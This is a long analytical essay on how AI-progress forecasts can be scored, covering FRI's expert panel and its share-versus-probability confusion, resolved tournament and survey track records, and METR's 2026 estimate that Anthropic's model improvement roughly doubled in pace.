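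The question is simple to resolve, but it tests forecasts of Bostrom's opinion as well as of AI. When asked directly, all three groups gave AGI a lower chance of arriving by 2070 than they gave Bostrom of affirming by 2050 that it exists. If a single superforecaster had given both median answers, at least 7.5 points of the 20.5% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI would have to come from futures in which he does so before AI meets the survey's definition. The comparison isn't exact, because more people answered the survey and it offered no reward for accuracy. But forecasters may well have expected Bostrom to use the term more loosely than the survey defined it.

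A single judge can also change their mind about what a word means, or die before the question resolves. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that names him as judge and runs to 2100 needs a rule for choosing a successor.

### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can act as a much larger judge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Most questions concern measured quantities, such as AI's share of US electricity use.

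One question in the first survey instead described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance programmer, completes years of research in months or days, and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The scenarios also cover robots, songs and holiday bookings.

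FRI asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. On average, the experts predicted 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". But in their first version, Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% as a probability, writing that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" that the world will most closely match the rapid scenario.

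Yarrow Bouchard points out the difference in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) and compares it to an election. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

In December 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked through an example with a panel of 57 people. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 49 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 13 to choose it if it doesn't. FRI scores the answers by squared error, under which the best forecast is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

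0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 people, or 37% of the panel.

Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median outcome, which is 13 of 57 people, or 23%. Raising the forecast above 13 would bring it closer to the result in 23% of cases but further away in 77%. The forecast equals the person's probability of rapid progress only by coincidence. The post's figures are slightly different, at 20 people (35%) and 11 people (20%).

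A third question is how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice. For the person in the example, who expects the panel to reach the right verdict either way, the answer is 23%. Someone who trusts the panel less would answer differently. In another of titotal's examples, the panel chooses "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, which gives

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

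The share and the probability are the same when forecasters expect a unanimous and correct verdict. Bouchard imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since the question was asked. Nearly all of them will agree on the facts, so Bouchard thought that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. That is the best answer under absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%, the person's probability. FRI's question would therefore have measured the probability of rapid progress if panelists expected such a verdict.

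Without that assumption, the 23% could mean many things. Let *s* be the share someone forecasts, *a* the share they expect if progress is rapid, and *b* the share they expect if it isn't. Under squared error, their probability of rapid progress is

(*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With *s* at 23%, the probability is 16% if they expect shares of 90% and 10%, and 33% if they expect 60% and 5%. With the shares in titotal's first example, it is close to zero. FRI didn't ask for *a* and *b*, so nobody can recover the probability from the published average.

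Panelists may not have made this calculation anyway. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some panelists may have given their own probability of rapid progress and others a vote share, so the average could mix the two.

### FRI's replies and correction

FRI changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A direct question about the scenarios would then have no agreed answer, so FRI couldn't compare forecasters' accuracy.

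Ezra Karger of FRI also argued that the panel's verdict is more trustworthy than one expert's. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what the other experts will say, and FRI can reward that panelist for getting it right. Karger added that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

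One forecast of the panel's verdict can't show what Bob believes about AI, though. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" might trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or might think that the panel votes at random. For this reason, titotal proposed asking both kinds of question:

- How likely is each level of progress?
- How likely is each level to be the panel's most common choice?
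- If progress is in fact rapid, what share of the panel will say so?

The first question would record what experts believe, and titotal thinks FRI could score the other two. But the third applies only if progress is rapid "by your estimation", so the forecaster decides whether the condition holds. If FRI used the panel's verdict instead, it would be asking forecasters to predict the size of the vote for "rapid" assuming "rapid" wins.

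The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities in a later question. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May survey that asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The experts' median was 80%, and their median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. FRI's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI itself, which omits both the panel and the assumption. An expert who gave both medians would put the chance of majority agreement by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

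### An ambitious "slow" scenario

The question offered no scenario in which AI stagnated, and Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. That scenario included AI that could write songs as good as a major record label's and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at less than 1 in 1,000, and worried that calling this progress "slow" would push panelists towards higher forecasts.

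One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI has since improved quickly at programming. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about three hours. The forecast that AI will be able to do half of all eight-hour programming jobs by 2030 no longer looks ambitious.

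That progress doesn't show whether the labels influenced the answers. FRI could test this by giving a random half of the panel a version with a stagnation scenario. If the average for "rapid" were much lower in that half, the original figure would partly reflect the choice of scenarios.

The scenarios describe how capable AI will be by a date, so the vote also won't show whether progress was steady or came in a sudden burst. A panelist who expects steady progress in everything might choose the top scenario, "rapid". Another who expects AI research to accelerate enormously while robots remain clumsy has to choose between "moderate" and "rapid".

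### When a verdict can test a causal model

A panel can test rival causal models if members of both camps would recognise the outcome. Organisers could give experts unlabelled reports of month-long research projects, some by AI systems and some by human teams, and ask which are better. An expert who thinks AI will soon automate research should predict more wins for AI than one who thinks open-ended work will remain difficult for AI. Both can judge the reports without accepting the other's theory, so the vote works much like a measurement.

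Organisers can check this by publishing each camp's votes separately. Suppose 90% of enthusiasts and 10% of sceptics vote in 2030 that progress was rapid. If enthusiasts make up 60% of the panel, "rapid" gets 58% of the vote, and if they make up 40%, it gets 42%. The majority verdict then depends on who joined the panel and who stayed until 2030. A forecaster who knew the members' opinions could predict it well without knowing anything more about AI. To prevent this, organisers could count a verdict only if most people in each camp agree with it, and announce beforehand how they will assign people to camps.

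Even questions about measurable outcomes can depend on such a verdict. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast growth under the same three scenarios. Their median forecast if AI progress is rapid by 2030 was 3.5% a year by 2050, about the rate after the Second World War. Statisticians will publish the growth figures, but this forecast should be scored only if the panel decides in 2030 that the rapid scenario happened. If the panel splits evenly, nobody will know whether to score it.

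Verdicts are least useful when the dispute is about causes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists who expected similar effects from AI often gave very different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without more staff. A later panel could vote on which explanation was right, but its members would probably rely on the causal models they already held. They would probably do the same if asked how fast takeoff would have been without government intervention. Forecasters would then be scored on how well they predicted expert opinion, and an expert whose causal model was correct but unpopular could come last.

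## What resolved forecasts show about track records

Some forecasts about AI can be scored without a panel because their deadlines have passed and anyone can look up the results. Most concern benchmark scores or revenue. They are the closest thing AI forecasters have to a track record, and organisers could use them to decide whose views on takeoff to give more weight.

Forecasters underestimated AI progress even in the earliest results. A researcher writing in a personal capacity on Open Philanthropy's website found that they had underestimated progress on benchmarks in a tournament with cash prizes on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Sarma and colleagues report that AI did far better than both AI experts and superforecasters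 had thought likely, and that the superforecasters missed by the most. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, who took part as well as organising the exercise, gave the best-calibrated forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, also asked short-range ones. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast on 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among them. The forum series *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two numbers, but the organisers' count is probably right.

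The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
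| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

A forecaster who thinks ten results are equally likely gives 10% to whichever one occurs, so a low probability for the actual outcome isn't necessarily a mistake. But AI did better than both groups expected on all four measures, and the experts gave each outcome more than twice the probability the superforecasters did. The experts' 8.6% for Olympiad gold was close to Christiano's 8% in the bet with Yudkowsky.

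Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but the same advance in language models led to all four results. If those results count as a single observation, the odds are only about 2.8 to 1, the typical ratio for one question.

The experts' lead disappears when FRI scores all 38 questions together. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The lead disappears partly because the experts' forecasts about climate technology were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters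 had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They may have done better on AI because they understood it, or only because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on. Four related questions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

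Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules suited the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The trend rule's success in these years is a poor guide to a takeoff, as is success on seed questions from a steady period.

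### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters about long-run risks, especially from AI, and that four months of argument barely moved either side. Accuracy on the short-run questions offered another way to choose between their views. If the most accurate participants had mostly shared one view of the long-run risks, other people would have had some reason to adopt it.

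FRI found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A real connection could still exist, because 38 questions measure accuracy imprecisely. Noise in a measurement weakens its correlation with anything else:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability.

Reliability here is the correlation between people's scores on two similar sets of questions. If it were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2, and a study of 169 people would miss it about a quarter of the time.

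The 38 questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy as well as AI, so a participant could score well by giving low probabilities to disasters while understanding little about language models. The long-run questions concerned catastrophe rather than takeoff speed, and someone who expects a very fast takeoff may still think it will go well. The tournament therefore doesn't support weighting people's views on takeoff by their general forecasting accuracy, but it didn't test whether weighting by accuracy on AI questions would work better.

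The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes US spending on computing research and the share of adults in rich countries who are in the labour force. FRI will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years share a view of the long-run risks. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, this check will come too late to help anyone prepare.

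### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people to forecast that year's results. It received forecasts from 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI analysed the survey results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The table's last column shows the median forecaster's predicted rise as a percentage of the actual rise, so a value below 100% means the forecast was too low. The starting scores include those of the o3 model, which OpenAI announced as the survey was starting.

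| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the rise predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
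| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, considering that some scores more than doubled. Two of the five were almost exact, though the RE-Bench result comes from one AI model on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. On Cybench, some forecasters based their forecasts on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny.

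The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey gave respondents a starting figure that was partly out of date, since OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

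Forecasts of risk were about as good as coin flips. Survey respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecasts for those three increases were 60%, 30% and 65%, for a total log penalty of 2.15 nats, compared with 2.08 for forecasting 50% each time. The 30% forecast was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where respondents doubted that AI could give much help to people without expertise.

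Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and they tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the other half. The two halves were about equally accurate, with a small and statistically insignificant advantage for those with longer timelines.

Two groups with different forecasts can tie if the outcome falls between them. On FrontierMath, forecasts of 31% and 50% would have missed by about the same amount. Such a tie is evidence against extreme forecasts on both sides, but gives organisers no reason to favour either group.

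However, few of these respondents were sceptics. Nine in ten expected such machines by 2040, so about four fifths of the people with "longer" timelines expected them in the 2030s. The result mainly compares people who expect transformative AI soon with people who expect it slightly later.

### LEAP's first outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, probably includes more economists and policy researchers than the AI Digest survey did, and its forecasts had larger errors in the first outcomes. In late 2025, LEAP asked its experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately.

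The Forecasting Research Institute writes that the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more, while Todd puts the score at 53% by the end of 2025. These could both be right, since 33% is a minimum. But 53% was also the best score on the test's medium-difficulty problems earlier in 2025, so Todd's figure may be for those problems instead. The 33% figure is safer, and it is enough to show that the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low.

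That result is less decisive than it looks. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. An AI with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best score by any AI model, so a lucky run by any one of them could raise the result. The forecasters should have allowed for this, but their error is partly about how much scores on a small test vary by chance.

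In a later wave, from April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute will have to account for when each person answered, because anyone who replied after that could have known that the horizon had already doubled.

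The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. A year later, AI seems to have solved one. Todd, who joined the panel that August, had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, a log penalty of 2.7 nats if the solution holds up. AI researchers surveyed in 2024 had mostly expected it to take decades.

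FrontierMath allows a rough comparison of the panel with the AI Digest respondents. In LEAP, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. The median AI Digest respondent had predicted 40% by the end of 2025 and was right. By September 2026 the score was 94%. The AI Digest respondents, mostly junior people who follow AI closely, forecast this benchmark better than a panel chosen for its expertise. But they had volunteered for a survey about rapid AI progress, and their enthusiasm would have made their forecasts less accurate in a slow year.

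### Forecasters who grade themselves

Several people who grade AI forecasts have forecasts of their own to defend. Todd compares predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public over 18 months, and includes Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Company leaders seldom give probabilities, so this ranking depends on which of their statements Todd counted and how Todd interpreted them.

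The date of the comparison also matters, because by October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but usually couldn't yet have proved too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by December, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd counts his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies among three that fell inside their stated ranges, but it may still turn out too high. Another of the three, a time horizon of about six hours, also had until the end of the year.

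This bias can't explain misses as large as those in mathematics, but it does mean that the evidence available in October couldn't support the claim that "almost everyone underestimated it." Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Todd attributes the early errors in Todd's forecasts to assuming, in many of them, that AI progress would run at a pace halfway between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay at the new pace or return to the old one. It stayed at the faster pace, and the forecasts improved after Todd switched to that pace at the end of 2025.

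Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have also graded it, putting progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd, drawing on a later update from the AI Futures Project, gives an overall figure of 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. At 80% of the pace, an event that the scenario places 12 months away would take 15 months.

The graders may have scored their own scenario generously, though they did publish the finding that it was too fast. A bigger problem is that a single figure for pace combines very different predictions. Actual revenue was well above the scenario's, which has the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Giving revenue more weight would produce a higher figure for pace.

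*AI 2027* is also a single story, the one its authors thought most likely. It doesn't attach a probability to each event, so proper scoring rules can't be applied to it directly. Its most disputed part, in which AI research accelerates enormously, is set in 2027. Critics who expected rapid progress until then and nothing dramatic afterwards would therefore have done just as well so far.

### How much weight the records should shift

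One argument for applying these records to takeoff is that an acceleration should appear first in benchmarks. FRI asks about hard programming problems because AI that solves them could help improve AI. If AI research sped up, scores on such problems would probably jump well before world output did. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate AI progress may therefore also be late to recognise a takeoff. Superforecasters' predictions were too low in Steinhardt's experiment, in the 2022 tournament and on revenue in 2026, which is hard to explain as bad luck on a few questions.

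Even so, shifting the weights would change a combined forecast only modestly. In METR's pilot, experts gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. These were different people from the tournament's participants, but an organiser might still borrow the tournament's results to weight them:

| How the organiser weights experts against superforecasters | Combined forecast |
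|---|---|
| Equally, in line with the tie on all 38 questions | 14% |
| 2.8 to 1, treating the four AI results as one observation | 17% |
| 65 to 1, treating them as independent | 20% |

Choosing which questions to count therefore matters more than making the scores more precise. Counting only the AI questions seems reasonable for a forecast of next year's benchmarks. For a forecast of takeoff, the organiser would also have to believe that the experts did better because they understood what drives AI progress, and the climate results give some reason to doubt that.

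The records also mostly measure how high scores rose, whereas a takeoff depends on whether the rise speeds up. Suppose three people forecast a capability index that has been rising by 10 points a year. The first expects that to continue. The second expects a steady 20 points a year. The third expects the rise to accelerate, with 15 points in the first year, 25 in the second and far more after that. The index then rises by 20 points in each of the next two years.

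After two years, the index is up 40 points. The first forecaster's prediction was 20 points too low, while the other two predicted the total exactly. Those two differ only in the yearly rises they predicted, and the actual rises were closer to the prediction of the forecaster who expected steady progress. Most misses in the resolved forecasts are underestimates like the first forecaster's. They are good evidence that progress was faster than many people expected, but much weaker evidence that it will keep getting faster. Todd's account of the two trends fits this reading, since Todd's forecasts improved from following the faster trend, not from predicting another break in it.

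People with opposed causal models, such as Erdil and Lifland, can also make similar short-run forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, respondents with short and long timelines tied in accuracy, as one would expect if many of them disagreed mainly about what benchmark scores mean for real work. The tie is no reason to give either side more weight, however many more benchmark questions resolve.

Past records may also be out of date. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster in LEAP expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, while the median expert expected 2030. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts had. An organiser who adjusts superforecasters' AI forecasts upwards because of their 2022 forecasts might now be correcting an error that the superforecasters have already corrected.

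AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). AI forecasters could cheaply supply long track records on AI questions. But in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander treats their skill at conditional forecasts as an open problem, and many useful questions about takeoff are conditional.

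For now, the records justify discounting low forecasts of next year's benchmark scores from people who have repeatedly been too low. They may also justify a small shift towards the AI experts' view of acceleration. A larger shift would require resolved forecasts of outcomes on which the rival views of takeoff differ, such as the change in the pace of research. METR's estimate for one company in autumn 2026 is the first measurement that could begin to score forecasts of that change.

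## Measuring acceleration directly and scoring forecasts against it

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much faster its AI was improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. The internal data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to try them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

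METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace wouldn't have surprised them.

### How METR reached a factor of two

The main public evidence on acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

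| Basis of the estimate | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 also plausible) |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. If a new model solves 90% of a benchmark and the previous one solved 80%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the extra tasks were. Most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well, so we can't use the data to choose between them.

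METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. If its normal pace was 12 points a year but its baseline pace was only 10, a later pace of 19 would give a multiplier of 1.9, when the better figure, measured against the normal pace, would be about 1.6.

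Scores from unreleased models helped METR distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models' scores alone could be consistent with one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise the old pace of growth. The scores of newer internal models make that explanation less plausible.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. AI could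 not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

Outsiders can check little of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

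Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The published index alone gives readers good reason to believe that progress sped up, but they have to trust METR's judgement to prefer a figure of 2 over 1.4.

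### Epoch AI's earlier test

Seven months earlier, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had looked for acceleration using public data from many developers. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, two separate lines, an exponential curve, and a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions of later scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This tests how well each curve forecasts, which matters because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

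Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from fitting one line to earlier models and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models' scores started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted scores nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

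WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which may suit recent training methods less well. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train AI by trial and error. Progress may have sped up less on tasks without checkable answers.

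The acceleration that Epoch AI found began in 2024, inside METR's baseline period. Suppose a company's score rose at 10 points a year for the first half of the baseline and 25 for the second half, an average of 17.5. Doubling that average gives 35 points a year, which is 3.5 times the pace before reasoning models. The same progress would therefore be a much larger acceleration when measured against an earlier baseline, like the one in METR's threefold-acceleration question.

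Epoch AI associates the 2024 acceleration with a new kind of training and more computing power per answer. It doesn't claim that AI was doing the research. Progress can therefore speed up without the feedback loop that forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on, so evidence about the cause of an acceleration matters as much as the multiplier.

### A forecast of under 4%

The AI Futures Project published its previous forecasts on 16 August, four days after METR began its work at Anthropic. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August simulation gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up at least that large by November 2026, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three authors.

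If the 1.7 is correct, the log penalty is at least −ln 0.04 ≈ 3.2 nats, whereas a forecast of 50% would have had a penalty of 0.7 nats. The result was no more probable under the other authors' settings, so their penalties are at least as large. These penalties apply to the simulation's results, which the authors adjust for other considerations when they state their overall views.

The penalty also looks worse than it should because nobody had chosen 1.7 as a threshold beforehand. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster predicts a quantity, the probability they gave to a result at least as high as the actual one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its log penalty averages 1 nat. The 3.2 nats should therefore be compared with 1, not 0.7. A calibrated forecaster would still get a penalty this large only about once in 25 forecasts, so the miss is real evidence against the simulation.

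Other forecasts were also too low but can't be scored this way. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but gives no probability for that range. By late September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, so anyone who forecast in October had much better information than Kokotajlo did in August.

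### Scoring against an uncertain measurement

All these scores treat 1.7 as a known outcome, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 suggests it is uncertain. METR didn't attach a probability to the range, so this calculation assumes that it has an 80% chance of containing the true multiplier, and that the multiplier follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centred on 2. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration on that scale, the total multiplier must be at least 1.94 for AI's part to reach 1.7, because 1.94^0.8 ≈ 1.7. That has about a 54% chance. The chance falls to 28% if AI's share is 60% and rises to 69% if it is 100%. Weighting the three shares equally gives about a 50% chance that the event happened.

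One way to allow for this is to average the penalties for the two possible outcomes. If *w* is the chance that the event happened and *p* the forecast, the expected penalty is

−*w* ln *p* − (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *p*).

The table compares a 4% forecast with an imaginary rival forecast of 40%.

| Chance that the speed-up was at least 1.7 | Penalty for 4% | Penalty for 40% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.22 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
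| 75% | 2.42 | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 1.63 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

If the chance that the event happened is 50%, the penalty for the 4% forecast is about half what it was. The rival still scores better, and would score worse only if that chance were below 17%.

This method requires someone to choose *w*, and people who started with different views of takeoff will choose differently. Organisers can avoid the problem by asking how probable each forecast made the evidence. Suppose METR's findings were four times as likely if the speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. Someone who had given the larger speed-up a 20% chance would then move to 50%. The 4% forecast implies that the findings were 0.04 × 4 + 0.96 = 1.12 times as likely as they would be if the speed-up were certain to be smaller, and the 40% forecast implies 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 = 2.2 times. The evidence therefore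 favours the second forecaster by about 2 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 if the speed-up were known to be at least 1.7. However confident the two forecasters are, findings of this strength can't favour either by more than 4 to 1.

It is simpler to ask people to forecast the published number itself, such as METR's central estimate in a year. The outcome will then be known exactly, and forecasters have to allow for measurement error in their ranges, so those who trust METR's measurements least should give the widest ranges.

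### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates that a doubled pace would require AI to multiply Anthropic's research labour by about ten. That would be like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would have to coordinate.

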